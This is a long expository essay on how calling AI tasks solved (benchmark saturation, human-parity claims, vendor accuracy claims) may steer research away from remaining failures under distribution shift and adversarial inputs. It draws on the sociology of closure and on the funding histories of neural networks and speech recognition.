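# How declaring an AI problem solved shapes later safety and robustness work

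## What it means to call an AI problem solved

People call a problem in artificial intelligence (AI) solved when a computer system does so well on it that they see little point in further improvement. They usually judge this by a score, either one close to the maximum on a standard test or one that matches the scores of people who took the same test. Researchers, companies and journalists have called image recognition, speech transcription, translation and Go solved, and they now make such claims often. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes tests for language models, the systems behind chatbots, as "created and solved with clockwork regularity".

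Systems that pass such tests still fail, sometimes on inputs their builders never tried and sometimes on inputs chosen to break them. The question is whether declaring the problem solved makes those failures last longer, by drawing researchers and funders away before anyone has dealt with them.

### How a benchmark works

Most of the systems at issue learn from examples. MNIST, a small collection of handwritten digits from 1998, shows how researchers test them. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes each item as a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels with a label, the correct answer from 0 to 9. The usual version has a training set of 60,000 images, which builders may use however they like, and a test set of 10,000, which the system must label without having learned from them. The system's accuracy is the share of test images it labels correctly.

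*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes a benchmark as a learning problem, a dataset split in this way, a scoring rule, and a leaderboard, which is a public table that ranks systems by score. Yann LeCun, one of MNIST's creators, kept its leaderboard on a personal website. In February 1999, the simplest method listed there misread 12% of the test digits, and the best neural network misread 0.7%.

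A system's test error estimates the fraction of images it would get wrong in an endless supply from the same source. If the test set holds n images xᵢ with labels yᵢ, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the test error of a system f is (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ). Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify the estimate: the test images are independent of the system, they are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and there are enough of them.

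MNIST's history shows why the phrase "from the same source" matters. In the original data, the training digits came from about two thousand employees of the US Census Bureau and the test digits from five hundred high school students. MNIST's creators mixed the two groups before splitting them again into training and test sets. This allowed a cleaner comparison between methods, but the benchmark could no longer test whether a system trained on the employees' digits could read the students' digits.

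Many benchmarks come with a human baseline, the score of people who attempt the same test. These baselines can rest on very little evidence. Hardt and Recht recount that a 1991 study of postal digits put the human error rate at 2.5% in one experiment, 1.51% in another and 2.37% in a third. For ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, the commonly quoted human error rate is 5.1%. It comes from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. A second person, who practised less and labelled only 258 images, got 12% wrong. In 2015 researchers announced the first system to surpass human-level performance on ImageNet, using 5.1% as the human level. If they had used the second person's result instead, a system could have made more than twice as many mistakes and still counted as matching people.

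### Four meanings of "solved"

In the study of games, "solved" has an exact meaning. Checkers has roughly 5 × 10²⁰ possible positions, and Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, proved by computer that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. They computed the outcome of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all, by working backwards from finished games. They also searched forwards from the start for lines of play that reached this database, and 19 three-move openings were enough to settle the value of the starting position. The result is a strategy that never loses against any opponent.

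Checkers is only "weakly" solved, which means that the strategy covers play from the starting position. A strong solution would give the right result for every position that can arise. The proof rules out a loss, but it does not necessarily show how to win if the opponent blunders. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguished solving a game from merely playing it better than people, noting that programs of superhuman strength already existed for chess, Othello and checkers but were "not perfect".

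A near-perfect benchmark score is weak evidence that a problem is solved. The best methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, and Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the field regards the benchmark as too easy and essentially solved. An accuracy of 99.87% means 13 wrong answers in 10,000. It doesn't show which digits were misread, or how well the methods would work with a different scanner or another country's handwriting. At this level the benchmark is no longer useful for comparing methods, since a rival at 99.80% would misread only seven more images. Researchers call this saturation, and it is hard to diagnose. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) leaves the task of distinguishing genuine saturation from a temporary plateau to future work.

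Human parity is the claim that a system's score equals a measured human score on the same test. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported the first "near-human performance" on MNIST and a system that outperformed people by a factor of two on a traffic sign benchmark. Any weakness in the human baseline weakens such a claim. The claim also compares averages, so a driver and a program that each misread one sign in a hundred may misread different signs. The driver might fail on signs half hidden by snow, while the program might fail on a fully visible sign with a sticker on it, which no driver would misread.

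Sellers may consider a problem solved when their product is good enough to sell. Workado, an American company, advertised a tool that it said could tell with 98% accuracy whether a person or an AI program had written a text. According to *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), a notice from the US Federal Trade Commission, the underlying model had been trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers submitted marketing copy. On non-academic text from AI programs, its accuracy was around 53%. Workado settled these allegations by consent order, so they were never tested at trial. If they are true, the 98% could have been an honest measurement of the tool's accuracy on academic writing, but not on the text its customers submitted.

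A proof covers every case within its scope. Ceiling scores and parity claims each rest on a sample, and sales claims often rest on less, so all three can hold however often a system fails outside the sample, and usually even if it fails a few times inside it. Almost every recent declaration that an AI problem is solved is one of these weaker kinds.

### Distribution shift

The Workado case, as the FTC describes it, is an example of distribution shift. If p(x, y) is how often an input x and its correct label y appear together in the data the system learned from, and q(x, y) is how often they appear together in use, there is a shift whenever p(x, y) ≠ q(x, y). *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) proposed this as the standard definition, building on *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues),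 the book that introduced the term "dataset shift". *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) still frames the problem as a difference between two such joint distributions. Moreno-Torres and colleagues also found at least six other names for the same idea, which make work on the problem hard to count and, they complained, hard to search for.

The definition covers several different situations. The inputs may change while the correct label for each stays the same, as when people switch from pencils to felt-tip pens. The labels may change in frequency, as when a digit reader moves to a district whose postcodes contain many nines. In the hardest case, the relation between input and label changes. For example, a "1" with a long upstroke, as many Europeans write it, can look just like an American "7", so the same marks can need a different label.

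A change in the mix of cases can be enough to make a system much less accurate. Suppose a digit reader gets every neatly written digit right and half of the scrawled ones. Its makers test it on 1,000 digits, most of them neat. A customer then uses it on forms that people fill in standing up and in a hurry, so more of the digits are scrawled and the reader makes more mistakes.

| | Neat digits | Scrawled digits | Correct answers | Accuracy |
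|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 900 | 100 | 900 + 50 = 950 | 95% |
| In use | 400 | 600 | 400 + 300 = 700 | 70% |

Neither the reader nor the difficulty of any single digit has changed. If h is the share of scrawled digits, accuracy is 1 − h/2, and h has risen from 0.1 to 0.6. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls the general form of this sub-population shift. The data are a weighted sum of K groups, Σ αᵢ pᵢ(x, y), and in use the weights change from αᵢ to βᵢ while the groups stay the same.

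The example also shows why a high score can make further work look pointless. Suppose an engineer raises accuracy on scrawled digits from 50% to 80%. The test score rises only from 95% to 98%, a gain that few people would notice on a crowded leaderboard, but accuracy for the customer rises from 70% to 88%.

Test sets can easily contain too few hard cases. Moreno-Torres and colleagues describe how samples over-represent the groups that are easiest to survey, such as students at the researcher's own university. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that ImageNet's makers discarded images when the paid annotators disagreed about the labels. That made the labels more accurate, but it may well have removed some photographs that people find difficult.

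*WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, measures the damage from a shift as the gap between a standard model's score on data like its training data and its score on the shifted data. Deciding what counts as "like its training data" requires a separate judgement for each dataset. *WILDS* also examined other datasets with real shifts but left them out because performance did not drop much.

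Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems reports in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that the ranking of image classifiers carries over well from one dataset to another, but their accuracy figures do not, even between similar datasets. The stable ranking helps people choose between two systems, but it doesn't support a claim that a task is solved, because that claim relies on the accuracy figure.

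### Adversarial examples and robustness

An adversarial example is an input chosen on purpose to make a system fail, whereas distribution shift can happen without anyone intending harm. For images, the usual definition starts with an input x that the system f handles correctly and adds a small change d. The tester limits the size of d to a bound e, low enough that a person would still give the same answer. If f(x + d) differs from f(x), then x + d is an adversarial example. In MNIST, where each image is a grid of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1, a bound of e = 0.1 could mean that no pixel may change by more than 0.1.

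An ordinary test averages performance over the inputs in the test set, while an adversarial test looks for the worst change to each input within the bound. A random sample of digits will hardly ever contain the particular pattern of faint grey specks that makes a model read a 3 as an 8, so a model can score 99.87% on the ordinary test even if an attack works on nearly every image. The same logic applies to games, where the attacker searches for unusual moves instead of altering pixels.

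Robustness is the degree to which a system maintains its performance when its inputs change or when someone chooses them to defeat it. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat it as a relation between a score and a specified change. This is useful because a classifier can be robust to dim light but fail on images with grey specks, and calling it "robust" without naming the change leaves out what users need to know.

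### The question as a chain of causes

The worry about declaring a task solved is that money and attention will then move elsewhere, leaving fewer people to work on the remaining failures, and that somebody who relies on the system will eventually come to harm.

People called checkers solved decades before anyone had solved it exactly. In 1962 (1963 according to a later account by Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues), a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM won one game against Robert Nealey. IBM billed Nealey as one of the country's foremost players, but his tournament record did not support that. Samuel never said that he had solved checkers, but others soon said he had. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, researchers moved on to chess and largely ignored checkers for over 25 years, although the program lost all eight of its games against the two finalists of the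 1966 world championship. In 1992 Schaeffer, who later led the team that solved the game, asked a member of Canada's research council why it had turned down a grant request for work on checkers. The reply began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

The story is striking but weak evidence. It comes from the applicant whose request failed, and the only evidence that the label cost money is one remark in conversation. Chess had more prestige and might have drawn the researchers away anyway. Checkers was not completely neglected either, since a group at Duke University built a strong program in the 1970s. The story also doesn't show that neglect led to harm, because nobody was harmed by a bad checkers program.

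Each link can fail for a different reason, so each needs its own evidence. Researchers may leave a topic first and call it solved later to explain why they left. They may also move to a harder version of the same task that still includes the remaining failures. A seller may cause harm by ignoring a published warning, in which case the harm didn't come from a lack of research. Calling a topic neglected also means comparing the work done on it with the work that would have been done without the declaration, which nobody can observe.

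Funding histories, publication counts and surveys are evidence of where money and attention went. Re-tests with fresh data and adversarial tests show which failures remained after a problem was declared solved, and records of failures in use show who bore the consequences. None of this evidence explains why researchers would stop asking a question they had not answered, which sociologists of science have studied under the name "closure".

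## Theory: how technical problems come to be treated as closed

A question reaches closure when the people concerned stop treating it as open, whether or not anyone has answered it. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), the sociologists Pinch and Bijker took this idea from studies of scientific disputes and applied it to machines. Their main example was the bicycle, whose design stayed unsettled for years in the late nineteenth century.

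Pinch and Bijker start from what they call interpretative flexibility, the idea that the same finding or machine can mean different things to different people. Sporting cyclists, for example, were content to ride the high-wheeled bicycle. According to Rosen's *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, women and elderly men saw a safety problem in it. Pinch and Bijker call people who share such a view a relevant social group. They write that for a dispute about a technology to end, "the problems need not be solved in the common sense of that word"; the relevant groups only need to see them as solved.

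For digit reading, the groups might include researchers, companies that sell digit readers, post offices, and people whose letters are sent to the wrong place. Each group could come to consider the problem solved for reasons that matter little to the others.

### Declaring the problem gone

Pinch and Bijker use the term "rhetorical closure" for cases where an experiment, a proof or an argument ends a debate without convincing the specialists most involved in it. In one of their cases, the Princeton physicist Robert Dicke reported in 1967 that the Sun is slightly flattened, wider across the equator than from pole to pole. Physicists counted the explanation of an oddity in Mercury's orbit among the main successes of Einstein's general theory of relativity. A flattened Sun could account for enough of the oddity to suggest that a rival theory of gravity was correct.

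By 1974, physicists had published eighteen major theoretical papers challenging Dicke's result. Then Henry Hill measured the Sun again, and his result contradicted Dicke and largely supported Einstein. The scientific press covered it widely, and the dispute was effectively over. Whenever the question came up later, physicists cited Hill as having shown that Dicke was wrong. According to Pinch and Bijker, nobody explored the possible loopholes in Hill's experiment, and physicists in general found the result more convincing than the specialists did. Hill may still have been right, since a sound measurement can also end a debate before anyone has checked it properly.

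Even a mathematical proof can lead people to treat a question as closed without checking. After David Bohm proposed an alternative interpretation of quantum mechanics in 1952, opponents kept citing John von Neumann's older proof against theories of that type and made little attempt to find out whether it was sound. The proof that checkers is a draw also closes a question, but it rests on a computation that other people can repeat.

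Pinch and Bijker's example from technology is an advertisement for the "Facile" bicycle. It warned cyclists against risking life and limb on high machines and offered a 40-inch or 42-inch Facile with "almost absolute safety". Engineers at the time knew that the bicycle's height and the rider's forward position were dangerous. The Facile may well have been safer than taller bicycles, since the rider had less far to fall, but the step from "safer" to "safe" was doubtful. A company takes a similar step when it announces human parity on one test and then calls the whole task solved.

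*The Social Construction of Technology*, a later assessment of this approach, describes rhetorical closure as a declaration that no problems remain and no more design is needed, which is very close to what people do when they declare an AI task solved. Such declarations can fail. Pinch and Bijker say only that the advertisement was an attempt to close the safety question, and cycle makers kept working on safety. According to Rosen, the "safety bicycle" took nineteen years to settle into its standard form, with low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond frame and air tyres. Women and elderly men who disliked high wheels were potential customers, which presumably gave the makers a reason to continue.

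### Winning a different race

The air tyre shows another way to reach closure. Dunlop and its other promoters presented it as a cure for vibration. Most engineers thought it was a monstrosity, and the public found it ugly and laughed at it. Sporting cyclists on high-wheelers didn't regard vibration as a problem, so a cure didn't interest them.

Then someone fitted air tyres to a racing bicycle. Spectators at the track laughed at first, but the bicycle outpaced all its rivals. Race organisers soon had to give high-wheelers a considerable head start over low-wheelers with air tyres, and before long no serious racer would compete on anything else. The public and the sporting cyclists had accepted the tyre as a way to go as fast as possible, although nobody had persuaded them that it was a good remedy for vibration. Pinch and Bijker call this closure by redefinition of the problem. It accounts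 for two of the three groups that had opposed the tyre, but they don't discuss how the third, the engineers, came to accept it.

They also note that this outcome was not logically necessary. One could argue that speed is not what matters most in a bicycle, or that a race track may not match everyday roads, just as a Formula One car shows little about what a family car needs. They treat racing as a form of testing, and a leaderboard is similar. All entrants take the same test and are ranked by a single number, and a win impresses people who never followed the original argument.

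A leaderboard also makes it easy to swap one problem for another. Someone may begin by asking whether a machine can read any handwriting a clerk can. MNIST replaces this with the question of which program makes the fewest mistakes on its test digits. The second question has a definite answer, which people can easily mistake for an answer to the first.

The comparison is limited because the air tyre really did reduce vibration, so people who bought it for speed also got a more comfortable ride, and no benchmark guarantees a similar bonus. But the tyre that is faster on the track is probably also faster on the way to work, even though its lap time doesn't predict how long the journey will take. Moritz Hardt found a similar pattern in image classifiers, whose rankings carry over to new data more reliably than their accuracy figures.

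### Why specialists may disagree with everyone else

The sociologist Harry Collins calls the scientists most closely involved in a disputed topic its core set. They do the experiments and develop the theories, and they usually know the weaknesses of a "decisive" result better than the wider community does. In *The Seven Sexes*, Collins (1975) argued that repeating each other's experiments rarely settles their disputes on its own, and the search for gravitational waves became the standard example.

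Einstein's theory predicts gravitational waves, but they are so weak that they are very hard to detect. Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland built a large aluminium bar that a passing wave would set vibrating, and in 1969 he claimed to be detecting about seven signals a day. Theorists found this hard to believe, because a universe that gave off so much energy would soon burn itself up. Six other experiments then failed to find the waves. But *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's seminar notes on Collins's account, records that Weber criticised all six experiments and that Weber's critics found fault with five of them.

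Collins calls the underlying difficulty the experimenters' regress. To find out whether detectable gravitational waves reach the Earth, physicists need a good detector. To find out whether a detector is good, they have to see whether it gives the correct result, but they disagree about what the correct result is. Running an experiment also takes skill, so anyone who dislikes a result can say that the other team lacked it.

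According to *Son of Seven Sexes* (Collins, 1981), the dispute ended around 1975 for everyone except Weber and his supporters. In this account, a series of forthright published statements about results that were ambiguous in themselves ended it, starting with one by the physicist Richard Garwin. In Feiten's notes, a member of the group whose paper was decisive says that an ordinary report of finding nothing "would have just sunk without trace".

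Weber's critics had also tried to escape the regress by calibration. They fed known electrical pulses into their detectors, persuaded Weber to do the same with his, and concluded that theirs were at least as sensitive. Collins (1985), in *Changing Order*, replies that Weber could have refused the test, because one can dispute whether an electrical pulse imitates a gravitational wave.

A benchmark removes much of this difficulty. If two laboratories disagree about how many MNIST digits a program misreads, they can run it and count. The regress returns when a system passes the benchmark but fails a re-test (a new test with fresh data, conditions or opponents). Defenders of the system can say that the new images are mislabelled or unnaturally hard, much as Weber said that the other detectors were poor. Critics can't show that the re-test is fair by pointing to the score a good system should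 get, because that score is in dispute. They can calibrate the re-test by giving it to people, but this helps only if both sides agree that an image most people find easy should also be easy for the machine.

### Black boxes and the price of reopening them

Once a question is closed, other people build on the answer. *Science in Action* (Latour, 1987) describes a computer scientist, John Whittaker, who in October 1985 switched on an Eclipse MV/8000 computer in Paris and called up a picture of the DNA double helix. He had no trouble with either. But in 1951 nobody knew whether DNA had two strands or three, and James Watson and Francis Crick twice announced a solution that failed. In 1980 dozens of engineers were struggling to make a prototype of the same computer run for more than a few seconds.

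Latour calls such settled things black boxes, a term from cybernetics for a device whose users need to know only its input and output. They are useful because they leave time for riskier work. Whittaker could take the helix and the computer for granted while working on a program to compare genetic sequences from laboratories around the world. The computer still had faults, and a maintenance man came every week to fix the minor ones. AI systems could end up in the same position, with a company correcting each error a customer reports while nobody studies why the errors occur.

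Black boxes can also be reopened. While working on DNA, Watson copied the shapes of its chemical bases from textbooks, which all agreed. Jerry Donohue, a crystallographer, objected that chemists had favoured those shapes for years on very weak grounds. He was right, and the correction helped Watson and Crick find the structure. The correction came partly by luck, because Watson was building on the textbook answer and happened to share an office with an expert who doubted it.

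Sometimes a disaster reopens a technical problem that had been treated as closed. In *Do not despair*, Bijker (1990) recalls driving with Pinch over a double-deck motorway in Oakland, California, on 16 October 1989 and hardly noticing it. The next day an earthquake brought down part of the motorway, and 42 people died.

Disputing a technical claim also costs money. Havstad and Brown, in *What STS and Philosophy of Science Can Offer Each Other*, take from Latour the point that a critic may eventually have to build a better laboratory than the one that produced the claim. As the cost rises, fewer people can keep objecting. In AI, the cost depends on the objection. Anyone who can query an image classifier can look for photographs it gets wrong, which may cost very little, but building a classifier that gets them right can cost far more. We should therefore expect published failures to accumulate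 faster than remedies, even if researchers don't lose interest in the problem.

### Where doubt is lowest

In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) proposes that committed users of a technology, who depend on it but don't build it, doubt it least. Its makers have considerable doubts because they know how it can go wrong. Doubt is also higher among people further away, especially those who prefer an alternative. The "certainty trough" is the dip in the middle of the curve when doubt is plotted against distance from the making of the technology. MacKenzie calls it an oversimplification to say that people who know a technology best trust it most and that ignorant people fear it. The people most likely to believe that a technical problem is solved may therefore be those who rely on the solution without having built it.

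MacKenzie had earlier studied the accuracy of nuclear missiles. *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), a blog post from an academic reading group, mentions a doubter from outside the missile programme, Barry Goldwater, who made the accuracy of inadequately tested missiles an issue in his 1964 campaign for US president.

If the pattern holds for AI, declaring a task solved should persuade buyers, managers and funders more readily than the people who built the system. The builders would still know about the remaining failures, but they might struggle to get money to work on them, because the people who set budgets tend to be among those with the fewest doubts about the technology.

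The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found the picture too simple for climate models. Many people both build and use the models, so producers and users are hard to tell apart, and modellers were sometimes less able than some users to see the shortcomings of their own models. The same may well be true of AI companies, whose staff use the systems they build. Relying on builders to judge what remains to be fixed would therefore be risky. A doctor who uses a program every day to read X-rays, for example, might notice a failure that its programmers miss.

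### Research that nobody does

Neglect is harder to study than controversy because it leaves fewer traces. In *Undone Science*, Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010) use the term for research that remains unfunded, incomplete or ignored although social movements or other civil society groups consider it worth doing. The idea draws heavily on the work of their co-author David Hess, who argued that elites set the agenda for public and private funders, so research tends to follow the interests of privileged groups. Frickel and colleagues stress that this is only a tendency, since funders differ and some research needs no outside money.

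Their most developed case concerns chlorine. In the early 1990s, environmental groups and an official advisory body on the Great Lakes wanted regulators to presume that chlorinated chemicals were dangerous as a class. Industry and the regulators preferred to assess each substance separately. The campaigners replied that there were tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of these substances, too many to assess one by one. They also argued that alternatives might have existed if chemists had put as much effort into them as they had put into chlorine over the previous century. One informant, who opposed a ban, agreed that a society without chlorine was possible and said that people were "captives of our past".

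Robustness research faces both difficulties. A tester who checks a classifier against one kind of altered image at a time has the same problem as the regulators, because the number of possible alterations has no practical limit. And if researchers have spent years improving one type of system for one type of benchmark, nobody can say how robust the alternatives would have become.

Undone science need not involve bad faith. Kourany and Carrier (2020), in *Science and the Production of Ignorance*, relay the historian Robert Proctor's distinction between ignorance created as a strategic ploy and ignorance that is an unintended by-product of research choices. Neglect after a problem is declared solved requires only the second kind. *Undone science and social movements* points out that shifts in funding from old fields to new ones change what is known and unknown.

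The concept only partly fits AI because it depends on an organised group that asks for the missing research. Many AI failures, such as digit readers' errors on felt-tip writing, have no group campaigning for research on them. Frickel and colleagues also leave open how far their findings apply to other sciences, since three of their four case studies deal with health and the environment.

### Three objections

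The realist objection, which applies most directly to Collins, is that some problems close because somebody has answered them. Romina Zuppone argues in a doctoral thesis that scientists had good internal grounds for ending the disputes that Collins describes. Feiten argues more narrowly that although physicists told Collins they judged experiments partly by the experimenter's reputation, personality or nationality, this doesn't prove that they had no scientific criteria. The philosopher Allan Franklin criticised Collins's account in 1994, and Collins replied that he had never said that Weber's critics were irrational or that replication was impossible. Later events favour the critics, because the gravitational waves that physicists detected in 2015 were far too weak for Weber's bars to have picked up.

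The objection leaves the concept of closure intact, because closure concerns when people stop asking, and they may stop for good reasons. But it rules out Pinch and Bijker's principle that a sociologist should explain true and false beliefs in the same way and stay impartial between them. A study of neglect cannot follow this principle, because the claim that researchers neglected a failure implies that the failure was real and still there, and only a test of the system can establish that.

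The political theorist Langdon Winner raised a different complaint in 1993, that this school of sociology explains how technologies come about but ignores how they then affect people. This is largely true of the bicycle study, which stops when the relevant groups accept the design, although someone whom a bicycle later injures may never have belonged to a group with any influence on it. The theory is still good at suggesting where attention will go, but whether the shift of attention did any harm is a separate question.

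A further objection is that closure is seldom complete. Humphreys (2005), in *Reframing social groups, closure, and stabilization in the social construction of technology*, divides the relevant groups into four broad categories according to their stake in a technology, and introduces the idea of temporary closure. In the case of the air tyre, the engineers still objected after the cyclists had accepted it. A claim that an AI problem is solved is therefore incomplete unless it specifies for whom. A phone company may be satisfied with automatic transcription while a deaf student who relies on it for lecture captions is not.

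### Four predictions

The theory does not yield a single forecast of what happens after a declaration. It supports at least four, and they conflict.

The question began with a worry about neglect. If declaring a problem solved convinces funders and managers but not specialists, funding falls while known failures remain. The concepts of rhetorical closure, the certainty trough and undone science all support this worry.

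In redirection, researchers move to a harder version of the task. Closure turns the old result into a black box that they build on, as Whittaker did. They may work on the old failures if the harder task includes them. A team that moves from single digits to whole handwritten forms will have to deal with scrawled digits, but it may never consider an opponent who alters the digits on purpose.

On the provocation account, declaring a problem solved draws critics. Dicke's claim about the Sun led to eighteen theoretical papers against it within seven years. A bold claim gives critics something specific to refute, and anyone who refutes it can expect attention. This should happen most often where refuting the claim takes little effort.

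Realists predict sufficiency, meaning that work stops because little of value remains to be done and the effort is better spent elsewhere. Checkers is a clear case, at least for the question of the result of perfect play, which was settled in 2007.

| Prediction | Work on the original task | Work on its remaining failures | What re-tests find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | Falls | Less than without the declaration | Failures that matter to somebody |
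| Redirection | Gives way to a harder version | Continues where the harder version includes them | Old failures shrink where the new work covers them |
| Provocation | May rise | Rises soon after the declaration | Failures, in papers that cite the claim |
| Sufficiency | Falls | Falls | Few failures that matter |

Neglect and sufficiency both predict a decline in publications, so only re-tests and records of harm can distinguish them. Recognising redirection requires following the same researchers into their next projects and checking which failures those projects cover. A burst of critical papers that cite the declaration as their reason would be evidence of provocation, but critics who were already at work before the declaration can't be counted as a response to it.

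More than one prediction may hold for the same task. For example, researchers might move to a harder benchmark while a funding agency closes its programme and a few critics publish attacks. The outcome may also differ by type of failure, so distribution shift and adversarial examples need separate checks.

### Testing for neglect

Neglect occurs when people do less work on a known or knowable failure after a problem is declared solved than they would have done without the declaration. Historians can count the work people did, at least roughly, but they have to estimate the work people would have done otherwise.

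One way to estimate how declaring a task solved affects later research is to compare the task with a similar one that nobody declared solved. Suppose researchers publish 40 papers a year on the failures of task A and 40 on those of task B. Someone then declares A solved, and five years later there are 50 papers a year on A's failures and 80 on B's. Research on A's failures has grown, but if it would otherwise have grown as much as research on B's, the estimated shortfall is 30 papers a year.

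That estimate may be too high. Suppose 10 of the new papers on B come from people who left A because of the declaration. Without it, B would have reached only 70, so the estimate for A also falls to 70 and the shortfall to 20. The comparison also assumes that A and B would otherwise have grown at the same rate. This is doubtful, because people tend to declare a task solved when progress on it has become easy to announce or when they are about to leave it anyway.

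When chance sets the date of a declaration, a change in research soon afterwards is easier to attribute to the declaration than to the state of the problem. On ImageNet, for example, researchers could have announced human parity earlier, with a worse classifier, if they had used the less practised of the two human labellers as the baseline. Declarations timed by chance are probably rare.

A failure can also persist because it is hard to fix. Many proposed defences against adversarial examples later failed, so the persistence of that weakness doesn't show that too few people worked on it. Evidence of neglect has to include a drop in effort, or at least a shortfall, whose timing fits the declaration that the problem was solved. Funding histories are a good place to look for this evidence because grants and research programmes have dates and budgets.

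## Funding histories: neural networks, speech recognition and protein structure

One of the best-documented closures in AI followed a declaration of failure. Most AI researchers gave up on neural networks in the late 1960s, and the field took them up again in the late 1980s. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) analyses this history using the concept of closure and draws partly on interviews with participants. In speech recognition and protein structure, by contrast, people declared the problem solved, and some of the funding before and after those declarations can be traced.

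### Neural networks: a narrow proof and a broad reading

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, introduced the best-known early type, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such machines can and cannot do.

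The perceptron in their proofs takes an image of n pixels, each either dark (1) or light (0). Each of its detectors computes a 0 or a 1 from some of the pixels. The machine multiplies the detectors' outputs by weights w₁, w₂ and so on, adds the results, and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold t. Training changes the weights and the threshold but not the detectors.

Suppose there are two pixels, with one detector for each, and the machine should answer yes when exactly one pixel is dark. It must answer yes for either dark pixel alone, so w₁ > t and w₂ > t. It must answer no when both pixels are light, so 0 ≤ t, and no when both are dark, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t. The first two conditions imply that w₁ + w₂ > 2t, and 2t ≥ t because t is not negative, which contradicts the fourth condition. No choice of weights meets all four conditions, however long the training lasts.

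A detector that takes in both pixels would fix this, but Minsky and Papert proved that the fix becomes impractical for larger images. To tell whether the number of dark pixels is odd, at least one detector has to take in all n pixels. The right answer depends only on the number of dark pixels, m, so averaging the weighted sum over every rearrangement of the pixels keeps every answer correct. If no detector takes in more than k pixels, this average is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. As m goes from 0 to n, the right answer changes n times, so the polynomial has to cross the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross it at most k times, so k must be at least n. Minsky and Papert proved a similar result for telling whether the dark pixels form a single connected shape, where the number of pixels that some detector must take in grows without limit as the image grows.

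The theorems are correct, but they concern machines with only one layer of adjustable weights. A second layer makes the two-pixel task easy. One inner unit switches on if at least one pixel is dark, another switches on if both are, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. Researchers in the 1960s lacked a good way to train the inner units. Minsky and Papert expected the extension to several layers to be sterile, but they presented this as an intuitive judgement.

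In a later article, Olazaran writes that people took the proofs to mean that neural networks could make no further progress and that AI had to abandon them. He argues that this reading prevailed because of the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach in which programmers give a computer explicit rules for manipulating symbols. Symbolic AI was becoming an established field with its own authorities and way of distributing money.

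The US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, provided most of the country's support for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). It concentrated at first on a few centres, including MIT, where one large computing project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI. When one agency pays for most of a field, the opinions of a few advisers can matter a lot. But *Funding a Revolution* also lists pattern recognition, the perceptron's main use, among the topics that DARPA's computing office supported in those years, so the agency had no general objection to the subject.

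Some of the leading groups had also changed direction before the book appeared. Charles Rosen's group at the Stanford Research Institute had built neural-network machines called Minos. By 1966 Rosen was running the institute's new Artificial Intelligence Center, which went on to build Shakey, a robot that relied on planning, language processing and machine vision. Bernard Widrow of Stanford University, who had built a network called Madaline, turned to adaptive filters for uses such as antennas and telephone lines. Neither could get networks with several layers to learn well. The book therefore can't have started the move away from neural networks, although Minsky and Papert had been making their arguments for some years before they published it. Year-by-year budgets for each group would show whether funding fell before researchers left.

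The question reopened in the 1980s, when several researchers showed that a method called back-propagation could train the inner units. It uses calculus to work out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts the weight accordingly. Olazaran treats the revival as further evidence that the proofs had always been open to more than one reading. That seems right, since the same theorems stood in 1969 and in 1989. In his thesis he makes the stronger claim that the winning side's technical superiority results from closure and so cannot have caused it. The perceptron case doesn't support this very well, because early networks had real technical limits, and reviving them took a working training method and faster computers as well as better rhetoric. His US interviews also date from autumn 1989, when neural networks were fashionable again and people who had stayed loyal to them had reason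 to remember the closure as unfair.

The neural network case was a declaration of failure, so it shows how people in AI come to treat a question as closed, but not what happens when they call a problem solved. Funders have a plain reason to stop paying for an approach they hear has failed. If they hear it has succeeded, they may stop because the job is done, or pay for more because the earlier funding evidently worked. In both cases, people draw a broad conclusion from a narrow result. Readers of *Perceptrons* generalized from single-layer networks to all neural networks, much as people generalize from a test score to a whole task.

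### Speech recognition before anyone called it solved

Speech recognition also lost its funding once because influential people thought it was making no progress. John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, chaired the committee that wrote the 1966 ALPAC report, which criticised work on machine translation. The committee declined to say how much the government should spend, but it wanted the money to go "toward important, realistic, and relatively short-range goals". Pierce was harsher in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter he published in 1969. He wrote that most people in the field behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", building elaborate systems from which nobody learned anything definite. He argued that a machine that could type whatever anyone said to it would need the intelligence and linguistic knowledge of a native speaker.

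The linguist Mark Liberman holds these two documents responsible for a funding winter from 1975 to 1986, during which, he says, there was no US research funding for machine translation or speech recognition. The dates fit rather loosely, because the winter began nine years after the report and six years after the letter, and in between, in 1971, DARPA started a large programme on speech understanding. Pierce's criticism may have given later officials a reason to stop funding this research, but it didn't end the funding by itself.

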